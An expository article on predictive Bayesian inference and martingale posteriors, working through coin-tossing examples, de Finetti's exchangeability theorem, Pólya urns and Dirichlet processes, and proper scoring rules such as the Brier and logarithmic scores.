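# Martingale posteriors and predictive Bayesian inference: replacing priors over parameters with predictions that can be checked

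## Priors, parameters and predictions

Bayesian statistics expresses uncertainty about unknown quantities as probabilities and revises those probabilities as data come in. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, two years after his death. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the same kind of reasoning in a 1774 memoir. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, an old name for reasoning from observed events back to their causes.

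A Bayesian statistician usually starts with a probability distribution over something nobody observes, such as the average effect of a drug, updates it with data, and forecasts new observations last, if at all. The predictive approach instead starts with probabilities for future observations and derives beliefs about the unobserved quantity from them. The idea goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. Its best-known recent form is the martingale posterior, which Fong, Holmes and Walker introduced in *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021).

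Both orders use the same few terms, and a coin is enough to define them. Somebody tosses it ten times and gets seven heads.

### From a prior to a posterior

A parameter, written θ, is an unobserved quantity that specifies one distribution of the data from a family of possible ones. For the coin, θ is the chance of heads, a number between 0 and 1. A parameter can also be read as a summary of the whole population. For the coin, that summary is the share of heads in an endless run of tosses, which equals the chance of heads.

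Given θ, the usual model treats the tosses as independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. "Identically distributed" means that every toss has the same chance θ of heads. "Independent" means that, for somebody who knows θ, the results of some tosses carry no information about the others. The probability of the ten tosses, in the order in which they fell, is then a product of seven factors θ and three factors 1 − θ:

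L(θ) = θ⁷(1 − θ)³

As a function of θ, with the data fixed, this is the likelihood. It peaks at θ = 0.7, the observed share of heads, and a coin with that chance makes the ten results about 2.3 times as probable as a fair coin does. The likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ, however. To get one, the Bayesian needs a prior: a distribution π(θ) for the parameter before the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

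π(θ | data) = π(θ) L(θ) / ∫ π(t) L(t) dt

The result is the posterior, the distribution of the parameter after the data.

Which prior suits a coin about which nobody knows anything? Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), let the unknown chance take any value from zero to one and weighted all the values equally. This is the uniform prior, π(θ) = 1. With it the posterior is proportional to the likelihood alone, and since the integral of θ⁷(1 − θ)³ from 0 to 1 is 1/1320,

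π(θ | data) = 1320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³

This curve belongs to the Beta family. A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b). A uniform prior leads to Beta(heads + 1, tails + 1), as *On Bayesian Estimation of Densities and Sampling Distributions* (2020) sets out, so here the posterior is Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 8/12, or 2/3. Ten tosses still leave θ quite uncertain. The posterior puts 95% of its probability between about 0.39 and 0.89, and gives a probability of 0.887 that the coin favours heads.

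### From the posterior to a forecast

The predictive distribution is the probability distribution of an observation not yet seen, given those seen so far. In the usual order it comes out of the posterior. If f_θ(y) is the probability that the model gives to a new observation y when the parameter is θ, then

p(y | data) = ∫ f_θ(y) π(θ | data) dθ

The forecast is an average of the model's forecasts under each value of the parameter, weighted by the posterior. Laplace also gave this rule, as the seventh of his principles of probability, and his example needs no integral. An urn holds two balls, each white or black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and sees white both times. Either one ball is white or both are. The two draws had probability 1/4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so if the two cases were equally probable before the draws, their probabilities are now 1/5 and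 4/5. The chance of white on a third draw is (1/5)(1/2) + (4/5)(1) = 9/10.

For the coin, the model's probability of heads given θ is θ. Averaging this over the posterior gives the posterior mean, so the next toss has probability 8/12 of heads. In the literature, P_n denotes the predictive distribution after n observations, so here P_10 assigns heads probability 2/3.

A forecast of the next two tosses takes more care. Under a given θ the chance of two heads is θ², and the average of θ² over Beta(8, 4) is

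(8/12) × (9/13) = 6/13, or about 0.46

The chance that tosses 11 and 12 both land heads is 8/12 × 9/13 = 6/13, about 0.46. For somebody who does not know θ, the two tosses are not independent, because a head on toss 11 is a little more evidence that the coin favours heads and raises the forecast for toss 12 from 8/12 to 9/13. Squaring the single best estimate of the chance of heads, 2/3, treats the tosses as independent and gives 4/9, about 0.44, which is too low. Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) work out the size of this error in *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence*. For a run of two, it equals the posterior variance exactly, which for Beta(8, 4) is 6/13 − 4/9 = 2/117.

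The error is small here, but it grows with the length of the run. Ten further heads in a row have probability 0.055 under the posterior and 0.017 under the shortcut. Polson and Zantedeschi give a higher-stakes example of four components that share an unknown chance of failure, with posterior mean 0.1. If that chance is certainly 0.1, all four fail together once in ten thousand times. If it is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19, the mean is the same, but joint failure is more than six times as probable. So the forecast of a single observation depends only on the posterior mean, while forecasts of longer runs also depend on the posterior's spread and, as the runs lengthen, its finer shape.

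### The same numbers without a parameter

Laplace noticed that the answer for the next toss follows a simple recipe. He stated it for an event that has happened every time so far; for a mixed record it reads

probability of heads next = (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Assuming the sun had risen every day for five thousand years of history, Laplace used the rule to put the odds of it rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. The rule suits a forecaster whose only information is the record of past outcomes.

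Suppose we are given the rule without its derivation. After seven heads in ten tosses, it gives a probability of 8/12 that toss 11 is a head. If toss 11 is a head, the record becomes eight heads in eleven tosses, and the rule gives 9/13 for toss 12. The probability that both tosses are heads is therefore (8/12)(9/13) = 6/13. This multiplication gives the same figure as the earlier average over the posterior, without using a parameter or a prior.

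The rule and the uniform prior give the same probability to every sequence of tosses, of any length. For any sequence of ten tosses with seven heads, the rule's probability is the product of its successive forecasts, starting with 1/2 before the first toss. The numerators for the heads run from 1 to 7, those for the tails from 1 to 3, and the denominators from 2 to 11, so the product is 7! × 3!/11! = 1/1320. This equals the integral of θ⁷(1 − θ)³ from the calculation with the uniform prior. The product doesn't depend on the order of the heads and tails, a property called exchangeability.

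A recipe that supplies the predictive distribution of the next observation after every possible past is a predictive rule. Laplace's belongs to a family that Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic View on Predictive Constructions for Bayesian Learning*, describe under the name of Dirichlet or Pólya sequences. Each rule in the family starts from an initial guess and counts it as if it were c observations. If the initial guess for the coin is 1/2, the forecast is

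(heads + c/2) / (tosses + c)

and c = 2 gives Laplace's rule. Somebody who has handled many coins and found them nearly fair might prefer c = 20, and would then forecast heads with probability 17/30, about 0.57, after the same ten tosses. In the language of priors, that person holds a Beta(10, 10) distribution in place of the uniform one. The choice of c does the work that the choice of a prior did. For this reason Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, warn that "learning without the prior" may have a prior implicit in it, and think it important, in practice as well as in principle, to find out which.

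### Forecasts that do not drift

Tosses that are i.i.d. given θ still inform one another when θ is unknown. Fortini and Petrone explain that the probabilities describe somebody's information, not the mechanics of the coin. If the same coin is used throughout, each toss gives information about the coin and so about the other tosses. A forecaster who treated the tosses as independent without conditioning on θ would give the eleventh the same probability as the first, whatever the earlier results, and so would never learn from them. That would be right in a case Laplace described, where the players change the coin at every throw and the past can shed no light on the future.

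How, then, should a forecast move as results arrive? The answer needs one more notion. The conditional expectation of a quantity, given the past, is its average value when each possible value has the weight that the past leaves it. Take as the quantity the forecast that Laplace's rule will give after toss 11. That forecast will be 9/13 if the toss is a head, which has probability 8/12, and 8/13 if it is a tail, which has probability 4/12. Its conditional expectation is

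(8/12)(9/13) + (4/12)(8/13) = 104/156 = 2/3

which is the present forecast. The forecast is sure to change, but nobody who uses the rule can say in advance that it will go up on average, or down.

A sequence of random quantities with this property, in which the expected next value given the past equals the present value, is a martingale. The usual illustration is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. That Laplace's rule has the property after every record, and not only after seven heads in ten, is clear from another way of writing it. Let p be the forecast after n tosses, and let x be 1 if the next toss is a head and 0 if it is a tail. The new forecast is

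p + (x − p) / (n + 3)

The rule moves the old forecast a fraction of the way towards the new result. Since x is 1 with probability p, the expected value of x − p is zero, so the expected change in the forecast is also zero. The fraction shrinks as n grows, so the forecast moves less and less.

A rule that forecasts heads with probability heads²/(heads² + tails²) fails the test. After seven heads and three tails, it gives toss 11 a 49/58, or 0.845, probability of heads. The probability for toss 12 would be 0.877 after another head and 0.754 after a tail, which average 0.858 when weighted by the rule's own probabilities for toss 11. The rule therefore gives heads a probability of 0.845 on toss 11 and 0.858 on toss 12, although nothing distinguishes the two tosses. After the same ten tosses, Laplace's rule gives 2/3 for toss 11 and every later toss.

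The posterior mean of a parameter is also a martingale. For the coin, this follows from the forecasts being a martingale, because the posterior mean equals the forecast probability of heads. Fong and colleagues keep a martingale condition on the forecasts but drop the requirement that the forecasts come from a prior.

### Which should come first

For the coin, a uniform prior updated by Bayes' rule always gives the same forecasts as Laplace's rule on its own, so no series of tosses could favour one over the other. Berti and colleagues make the general point that when observations are exchangeable, choosing a prior and choosing a predictive rule are equivalent ways to fix the probabilities of the data.

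The choice between starting from a prior and starting from a predictive rule matters partly because people have to justify their starting point. A probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss is about an observable event, and a long record of such forecasts can be checked against the outcomes. No toss reveals θ, the subject of a claim such as "θ exceeds one half with probability 0.887". In larger models the parameters may have no meaning outside the model, and a prior over thousands of them is hard to defend. *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model* (2026) takes the position that forecasts one step ahead are typically easier to motivate than priors. Battiston and Cappello (2025), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, see an advantage in being able to formally assess a learning rule for observable quantities. But Berti and colleagues concede that choosing a whole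 predictive rule directly may be as difficult as choosing a prior, and Fortini and Petrone observe that there is much less guidance on how to do it.

The other reason is that the two starting points are equivalent only in the exchangeable case. Many forecasting methods, including much of machine learning, don't specify a prior, and some don't correspond to any prior. Someone who starts from predictions can hope to use these methods and still get a distribution for a parameter. Whether that distribution should be called a posterior depends on the prediction rule, and Battiston and Cappello say it is still an open question which rules qualify.

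Statisticians disagree about whether beliefs about parameters or predictions should come first, and the choice may affect whether anyone can test the beliefs. De Finetti held that probabilities belong to observable events, and that parameters and priors follow from judgements about those events, above all the judgement that their order does not matter. In Philip Dawid's prequential approach, a forecaster states a probability for each observation before it arrives and is judged by comparing those probabilities with the outcomes. Fong and colleagues hold that uncertainty about a parameter is uncertainty about unseen data, so simulating that data from a predictive rule yields the posterior. Defenders of starting with parameters answer that a prior over a meaningful parameter expresses knowledge of how the data arise, which a rule for predicting the next observation can easily leave out.

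## De Finetti's view that parameters follow from judgements about observations

De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the bets that person would accept. *De Finetti’s Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) describes how these bets work. The person announces a number p for an event, and an opponent then picks a stake c, positive or negative. The person gains cp if the event fails to happen and c(p − 1) if it happens. Suppose the person announces 0.6 for heads on the next toss and also 0.6 for tails. An opponent who picks c = −1 for both bets wins 0.2 whichever way the coin falls. De Finetti called a set of probabilities coherent if no opponent can choose stakes that guarantee a win. From coherence he derived the ordinary rules that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add.

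A bet needs an observable outcome to settle it, and no toss reveals the parameter θ. For de Finetti, therefore, probability belongs to events that people can observe, and a parameter has a probability only as a step in the calculation from past observations to future ones. Fortini and Petrone (2012), in *Predictive construction of priors in Bayesian nonparametrics*, call parametric models "just a link of the chain". The observable event can also be in the past. In a 1974 preface, reproduced in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, de Finetti traces all probabilistic reasoning to someone's uncertainty about something, whether an unforeseeable future or an unnoticed past.

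But statisticians routinely put priors on parameters, and on this view it is not obvious what those priors are probabilities of. De Finetti answers with a judgement about observations, called exchangeability, and a theorem about what that judgement implies.

### Exchangeability as a judgement about information

Laplace's rule has this property because the order of heads and tails doesn't affect it. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering any finite number of its members leaves its joint probability unchanged. For three tosses, somebody who judges the order irrelevant must give HHT, HTH and THH the same probability, and likewise HTT, THT and TTH. HHH and TTT can have any probabilities, as long as all eight add up to 1.

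Fortini and Petrone use an urn to show that exchangeability describes what an observer knows about the draws and how the observer will learn from them. The urn holds white and black balls in a fixed proportion that the observer doesn't know, and somebody draws balls at random with replacement. An observer who thinks that the order of the colours carries no information judges the draws exchangeable. The observer's probabilities are then the same as if somebody had first picked the proportion at random from a prior, although nobody does this in the real experiment. A second observer, who suspects that someone added black balls to the urn halfway through, would not judge the same draws exchangeable.

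Exchangeability is often too strong a judgement for a whole dataset but reasonable for parts of it. A doctor may regard patients within each of two hospitals as interchangeable, but not patients from different hospitals. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability. Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2000) note in *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models* that results for ordinary exchangeability generally carry over to it almost directly.

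### The representation theorem

De Finetti presented his work on exchangeable events at the 1928 International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna. The standard reference for the theorem is *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937). Hewitt and Savage extended it to much more general kinds of observations in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products* (1955).

For an infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s, the theorem combines a statement about convergence with a formula. With probability one, the share of 1s among the first n observations tends to a limit as n grows. The limit is random, in the sense that nobody knows it beforehand. Call it θ, and let π be its distribution. Then any particular sequence of n observations that contains k ones has probability

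P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ)

This is the usual Bayesian model, with the likelihood of independent tosses under the integral and π as the prior. A forecaster who says only that the order of the tosses is irrelevant must assign probabilities as if they were i.i.d. given an unknown θ, so both θ and its prior follow from the judgement about the tosses.

For observations that are not 0s and 1s, the empirical distribution takes the place of the share of 1s. It gives weight 1/n to each of the n observations so far. With probability one it converges to a random distribution F, and

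P(X₁ in A₁, …, Xₙ in Aₙ) = ∫ F(A₁) × … × F(Aₙ) dπ(F)

where π, the distribution of F, is now a prior over all possible distributions of the data.

Coin tosses show why the formula holds. Suppose that K of N tosses are heads. Under exchangeability, every arrangement of the K heads is equally probable, so the first few tosses behave like draws without replacement from an urn with K white balls and N − K black ones. The probability that the first two tosses are both heads is (K/N) × (K − 1)/(N − 1). That is 0.467 for 7 heads in 10 tosses and 0.4898 for 700 heads in 1,000, whereas draws with replacement would give 0.49 in both cases. As N grows, the difference vanishes, and a given sequence of n tosses with k heads has a probability close to tᵏ(1 − t)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where t = K/N. The forecaster doesn't know K, so they average this quantity over the distribution of K/N. In the limit, the average becomes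 the integral above.

The argument also needs the share of heads to settle down. Let p be the probability of heads on one toss and q the probability that two given tosses are both heads. The mean squared difference between the share in the first n tosses and the share in the first N is then

(p − q)(1/n − 1/N)

which goes to zero as n and N grow. Under Laplace's rule p is 1/2 and q is 1/3, so the shares after a hundred tosses and after a million typically differ by about 0.04. (Convergence with probability one takes a finer argument, but the idea is the same.)

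### What a prior is a probability of

On this account, a prior is the forecaster's distribution for a limiting frequency. Someone with a uniform prior for the coin thinks the long-run share of heads is as likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 as between 0.7 and 0.8. This prior also implies a prediction about tosses that someone could actually make, which is that every number of heads from 0 to 100 in the first hundred tosses has the same probability, 1/101. Anyone who finds that absurd for an ordinary coin has a reason to reject the uniform prior without considering θ.

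De Finetti was wary of the infinite limit. His definition of coherence requires probabilities to add up only for finitely many events at a time, while the standard theory also requires this for infinite lists of events. Cifarelli and Regazzini report his example of what can happen without the stronger requirement, which uses the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion has only finitely many 1s. The share of 1s among the digits of any such number tends to 0. De Finetti nevertheless constructed a coherent probability under which any finite stretch of digits behaves like independent tosses of a fair coin. In a long finite run the share of 1s is then very probably close to one half, although its limit is certainly 0.

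The theorem's convergence "with probability one" thus relies on a mathematical convention that de Finetti did not think anyone was obliged to accept. The convention makes little difference in practice, because the share of heads in a very long run can replace θ. Under Laplace's rule, the share after a million tosses typically differs by only about 0.0004 from the share after any longer run.

For an exchangeable sequence, the predictive distribution Pₙ also converges, with probability one, to the same limit as the empirical distribution. Fortini and Petrone point out that this holds whenever the forecasts are a martingale, a condition weaker than exchangeability. Statisticians who reject de Finetti's view of probability take the observed frequency after many trials as the probability of the next success. De Finetti used the result for 0–1 data to account for this habit, since someone who judges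 the trials exchangeable will end up with nearly the same forecast.

But "with probability one" refers to the forecaster's own probabilities. A forecaster who is certain that θ is either 0.4 or 0.6, and thinks the two equally likely, has exchangeable beliefs about the tosses. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the forecasts will converge to 0.6. The theorem still holds, because this forecaster gave probability zero to a long-run share of 0.7. It guarantees only that people who judge a sequence exchangeable expect their forecasts to match the frequencies, not that the forecasts will match.

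### Why the sequence has to be infinite

An urn holds one white ball and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. White then black and black then white each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But they are not a mixture of independent draws that share the same probability θ of white. In such a mixture, the probability of two whites is the average of θ² over the prior. Two whites are impossible here, so θ would have to be 0 with certainty. Two blacks are also impossible, so θ would also have to be 1 with certainty, which is a contradiction.

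The pair fails because it cannot begin a longer exchangeable sequence. Any two draws in such a sequence would have to differ in colour, as the first two do, but three draws cannot all differ when there are only two colours. More generally, two members of an infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s cannot be negatively correlated, because their covariance equals the variance of θ. The correlation in an exchangeable sequence of N members can be as low as −1/(N − 1), which is −1 for the two balls and about −0.001 for a thousand.

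The mixture formula is therefore a very good approximation for a sample of ten households from a town of many thousands. De Finetti's position still has a problem of principle. He began by confining probability to what people can observe, but to obtain a prior from exchangeability, the forecaster has to extend the judgement to observations that nobody will ever make. Assuming only that the sequence could continue to some large N reduces the problem, but the formula then holds only approximately.

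### From a predictive rule to a prior

De Finetti's theorem starts from a joint probability for the whole sequence, which few people could write down directly. A predictive rule supplies one, because multiplying its successive forecasts gives the probability of any finite sequence, as it did for Laplace's rule. By a theorem of Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea, exactly one probability law for the infinite sequence has these forecasts. Any rule is allowed if it meets a technical condition on how its forecasts vary with the past, and one-step forecasts can't contradict each other.

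Most choices, though, give a sequence that is not exchangeable. Fortini and colleagues proved that two conditions on the forecasts are necessary and sufficient. One concerns the order of the past: Pₙ must stay the same when the n observations so far change places. The other is a swap condition on the next two observations. Given any past, and for any sets A and B,

P(next in A, the one after in B) = P(next in B, the one after in A)

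De Finetti had proved the result for two-valued observations in 1952. Under the swap condition, exchanging the last two observations of a sequence doesn't change its probability. If more observations follow, their forecasts don't change either, since they don't depend on the order of past observations. Any reordering of finitely many observations is a series of swaps between neighbours, so no reordering changes the probability.

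Laplace's rule passes both tests. After seven heads and three tails, it gives head-then-tail the probability (8/12)(4/13) and tail-then-head (4/12)(8/13), which are equal. The rule heads²/(heads² + tails²) also depends only on the counts of past heads and tails, but it gives the two continuations probabilities of 0.104 and 0.117, so it doesn't correspond to any prior.

Neither condition implies the other. Suppose the first toss is fair, and every later toss lands heads with probability 0.3 if the first was a head and 0.7 if it was a tail. Swapping the next two outcomes never changes their joint probability, but the order of past tosses matters. The forecast for heads is 0.3 after head-then-tail and 0.7 after tail-then-head, so HTT has probability 0.245 and TTH only 0.105.

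Fortini and colleagues apply the conditions to a formula that they found in many textbooks. It forecasts counts, such as the number of calls to a switchboard in an hour, using a Poisson model, the standard model for counts, with an unknown mean θ and a prior density proportional to 1/√θ. This prior is improper, meaning that its total is infinite, but the formula gives valid forecasts after a single observation. For the first count, however, the swap condition requires the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls to be in the proportions 1, 1/2, 3/8 and 5/16, and the numbers continue to fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. No probability distribution has these proportions, so in the standard theory no exchangeable sequence has the textbook forecasts. At least one solution exists among the finitely additive probabilities that de Finetti allowed.

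The conditions can also determine a rule almost completely. Suppose somebody's first forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Every later forecast is to be normal as well, with a mean that depends only on the sum s of the n observations so far and a variance that doesn't depend on the data. Fortini and colleagues show that exchangeability then leaves one number to choose, the correlation ρ between any two observations. The mean of the next forecast has to be

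ρs / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and its variance has to be (1 − ρ)(1 + nρ)/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). For ρ between 0 and 1, these are the forecasts of a familiar model in which the observations are normal with variance 1 − ρ around an unknown mean, and the mean has a normal prior with variance ρ. Nobody assumed an unknown mean. It appears as the limit of the running average.

Fortini and colleagues obtained a general result of this kind, and Fortini and Petrone give a simpler version. If the forecasts of an exchangeable sequence depend on the data only through some summary, such as an average, and change smoothly with it, then the limiting distribution belongs to a parametric family whose parameter is the limit of the summary. Choosing a parametric model therefore becomes a judgement that certain differences between datasets do not affect the forecasts, which a forecaster can consider directly, case by case.

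### Urns that learn

The best-known exchangeable rules come from an urn named after the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya. It starts with α balls, of which α₁ are white and the rest black. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it and adds another of the same colour. After n draws the probability of white is

(α₁ + whites drawn) / (α + n)

With one ball of each colour at the start, this is Laplace's rule. In general, the share of white balls in the urn converges to a random limit with a Beta(α₁, α − α₁) distribution, which is the prior that the urn's rule implies.

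Fortini and Petrone recount that the urn was proposed as a model of contagion, in which each case actually makes further cases more probable. For a coin, the same arithmetic describes only how the forecaster's evidence grows.

In 1973 David Blackwell and James MacQueen extended the urn from two colours to observations of any kind. The initial guess P₀ may now be any distribution, and α is the number of observations it counts for, like c in the rules for the coin. For any set A of possible values, if n_A of the n observations so far lie in A, the next one lies in A with probability

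Pₙ(A) = (α P₀(A) + n_A) / (α + n)

Blackwell and MacQueen proved that the resulting sequence is exchangeable and that the forecasts converge to a random distribution F. The implied prior is the distribution of F, which is a Dirichlet process. It is a prior over whole distributions and has no finite list of parameters. If one divides the possible values into finitely many sets, the probabilities that F gives them follow a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two categories. Most people would find this prior hard to think about, but the rule that generates it can be written in one line.

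The rule also makes the consequences of the prior easy to see. Take α = 2 and a smooth P₀, such as a normal distribution for people's heights. After ten observations, the eleventh is a fresh draw from P₀ with probability 2/12 and an exact repeat of an earlier observation with probability 10/12. Ten observations will contain about four distinct values on average, and the probability that all ten differ is one in 39,000. This is a terrible forecast for heights measured to many decimal places, which hardly ever repeat exactly.

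Repeated values are useful, however, when they represent hidden groups. In a Dirichlet process mixture, which Fortini and Petrone describe, each person has an unobserved value from the urn, and the measurement is that value plus noise. People who share a value form a cluster, and the number of clusters can grow with the data. Setting α to 0 removes the initial guess and leaves only repeats, which is the rule behind the Bayesian bootstrap, a resampling method.

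### Johnson's and Carnap's condition

The Cambridge logician William Ernest Johnson, who wrote about exchangeable sequences in 1924, before de Finetti, gave an argument for forecasts of this form. For observations that fall into k categories, such as the faces of a die, he assumed that the forecast for a category depends only on how often that category has come up and on the total number of observations. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later built the same requirement into his inductive logic.

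With at least three categories, this assumption is surprisingly powerful. Fix the total n and move one observation from category 1 to category 2, leaving the others alone. The forecasts must still add up to 1, so category 1 loses exactly as much probability as category 2 gains. The loss depends only on the count of category 1 and the gain only on the count of category 2. Because a third category can absorb the remaining observations, the two counts can vary separately, and the loss and the gain can match every time only if each extra observation is worth the same amount. Each forecast is therefore a straight-line function of its own count. Exchangeability then settles how the line changes with n. The result, which Sandy Zabell proved formally in 1982, is that the probability of category j next is

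(αⱼ + nⱼ) / (α + n)

where nⱼ is the count of category j, the αⱼ are positive constants and α is their sum. The proof also assumes that every finite sequence has positive probability and that the observations are not independent. The implied prior is a Dirichlet distribution.

If the categories are treated alike before any data are seen, the constants are all equal, and the only choice left is their sum, which Carnap wrote as λ. If a die has shown three sixes in ten rolls and λ = 6, each constant is 1 and the forecast probability of a six on the next roll is (3 + 1)/(10 + 6), or 1/4. The forecasts approach the observed frequencies as λ falls towards 0, and depend less on the data as λ grows.

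The argument fails with two categories because the count of one and the total already fix the count of the other, so Johnson's assumption rules nothing out. One must instead assume directly that the forecast is a linear function of the observed share. Persi Diaconis and Donald Ylvisaker showed that this assumption leads to a Beta prior.

Fortini and Petrone extend Johnson's result to data of any kind. If the observations are exchangeable but not independent, and the forecast for every set depends only on the number of past observations in that set and the total number, the prior must be a Dirichlet process. They add that the assumption is reasonable only for categories. With heights, for example, somebody who has just seen several people between 170 and 171 centimetres tall should raise their forecast for heights between 171 and 172, but Johnson's assumption doesn't allow nearby values to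 count in this way.

Even for categories, the Dirichlet process can discard evidence that a sensible forecaster would use. A biologist catches ten animals in an unexplored forest and wants the probability that the eleventh belongs to a new species. With α = 2, the Dirichlet process gives 2/12 whether the ten animals belonged to ten species or to one. The Pitman–Yor process, a two-parameter extension, also uses the number of species seen so far. It subtracts a discount d, between 0 and 1, from the count of each known species and adds the total subtracted to the weight for a new species. With α = 2 and d = 0.5, the probability of a new species is 7/12 after ten different species and about 0.21 after ten animals of the same one. Zabell showed that this rule, too, follows from a judgement about observations, namely that the forecast for a known species depends only on its own count and the total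 number of animals, and the forecast for a new species only on the number of species seen and that total.

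## The view that forecasts should be stated and scored

De Finetti tied probability to bets on observable events, but he still needed a judgement about an infinite sequence to obtain a prior. Several later statisticians wanted something more practical. They argued that a statistician should state forecasts of things somebody will actually see, and that other people should then score those forecasts.

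Harry Roberts gave an early version of the argument in 1965. Statisticians had used the predictive distributions that follow from a prior or a posterior mainly to plan studies, for instance to choose a sample size. Roberts suggested that they could also help in choosing and validating models. (Later model checks, which compare the real data with data simulated from a prior or a posterior, develop the same idea.)

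Seymour Geisser of the University of Minnesota went further. In *Predictivism and Sample Reuse* (1975), he argued that statisticians had put their emphasis in the wrong place, and that the parameters in many analyses were "completely artificial constructs". He made exceptions for the speed of light, because people can measure it, if only with error, and for the total of a finite population, because somebody could in principle observe its remaining members. Estimating either is really prediction. Geisser objected to parameters that exist only because somebody wrote down a convenient model. Christensen and Johnson (2008) report that he wanted to judge a model by how well it predicted.

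He argued partly that prediction makes statisticians accountable. A statistician who predicts is "at risk", because a client can secretly hold back a random part of the data and test the predictions on it, whereas nobody can check an estimate of something unobservable in this way.

One of Geisser's examples shows what a prior looks like as a forecast. Suppose that lamps fail at an unknown constant rate μ per year, and that the prior for μ is proportional to μ^(δ−1) e^(−γμ). Few people have opinions about δ and γ. Before any data, however, the prior implies that a lamp lasts longer than x years with probability

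(γ/(γ + x))^δ

With δ = 2 and γ = 10, the chance that a lamp lasts more than ten years is 1/4, a figure that a manufacturer can accept or dispute. If five lamps then last 30 years in total, δ becomes 7 and γ becomes 40, and the chance for the next lamp falls to 0.21.

Geisser also wanted methods for cases where nobody trusts a model. Suppose somebody guesses 100 for a measurement, and ten measurements then average 104 with a standard deviation of 5. The forecast of the next measurement could be a weighted average of the guess and the sample mean. To choose the weight, Geisser leaves out each measurement in turn, predicts it from the guess and the other nine, and takes the weight with the smallest total squared error. Here the sample mean gets a weight of 0.83, and the forecast is 103.3. The weight is just a number that improves the forecasts, with no true value to estimate.

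### Scores that reward honesty

A 70% forecast of rain is neither right nor wrong, whatever the weather does, so judging it takes a score. A scoring rule S(P, y) sets the penalty for a forecaster who stated the distribution P when the outcome was y. If the forecaster's real probabilities are Q, the penalty they expect from stating P is the average of S(P, y) over the outcomes, weighted by Q. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write this average as S(P, Q) and call the rule proper if

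S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

The rule is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Under such a rule, a forecaster who wants the lowest expected penalty has to state their real probabilities.

Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Take the absolute difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 from saying so, but only 0.30 from announcing that rain is certain. The Brier score, (p − y)², removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the forecaster's real probability is q, the expected score is

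(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest at p = q. In the example, honesty now costs 0.21 on average and false certainty 0.30.

The logarithmic score is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or the density, that the forecast gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, because stating P instead of Q raises the expected score under Q by the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) under Q, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The score ignores the probabilities of everything that didn't happen, and the penalty is infinite if a forecaster called the actual outcome impossible.

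For numerical outcomes such as temperatures, meteorologists mostly use the continuous ranked probability score. This is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", integrated over all values of x.

A perfect forecaster does best under every proper score, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that these scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose it rains on 5% of days. A forecaster who always states a 0.001 probability of rain beats one who always states 0.2 on the Brier score, but loses on the logarithmic score, where the 0.001 forecast incurs a large penalty on the few wet days.

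Proper scores also give forecasters a reason to be coherent in de Finetti's sense. The incoherent person who announced 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails gets a total Brier score of 0.52 whichever way the coin falls. Announcing 0.5 for each would have given a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.50. Under any of the usual strictly proper scores, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens.

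### One forecast at a time

Philip Dawid built a general approach to statistics on forecasts that are each stated before the forecaster sees the outcome. He called it prequential in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). His later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, explains that the word combines "predictive" and "sequential". His lectures, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, allow the forecasts to come from a statistical model, a mixture of models or a person's experience, because the assessment doesn't depend on their source.

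Dawid and Vovk (1999), in *Prequential probability*, state the main requirement as the weak prequential principle, under which an assessment of a forecaster should depend only on the forecasts issued and the outcomes, not on what the forecaster would have predicted after a different past.

Suppose four tosses of a coin give 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 is a head. One forecaster uses Laplace's rule, which gives the next toss a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being a head, where h is the number of heads in the n tosses so far. Another uses (h + 1/2)/(n + 1), which moves faster towards the observed share of heads. The table gives the probability that each rule assigned to the actual result, and the logarithmic score.

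| Toss | Result | Laplace's rule | Log score | Second rule | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.750 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.250 | 1.386 | 0.167 | 1.792 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.511 | 0.625 | 0.470 |
| All four | | 0.050 | 2.996 | 0.039 | 3.243 |

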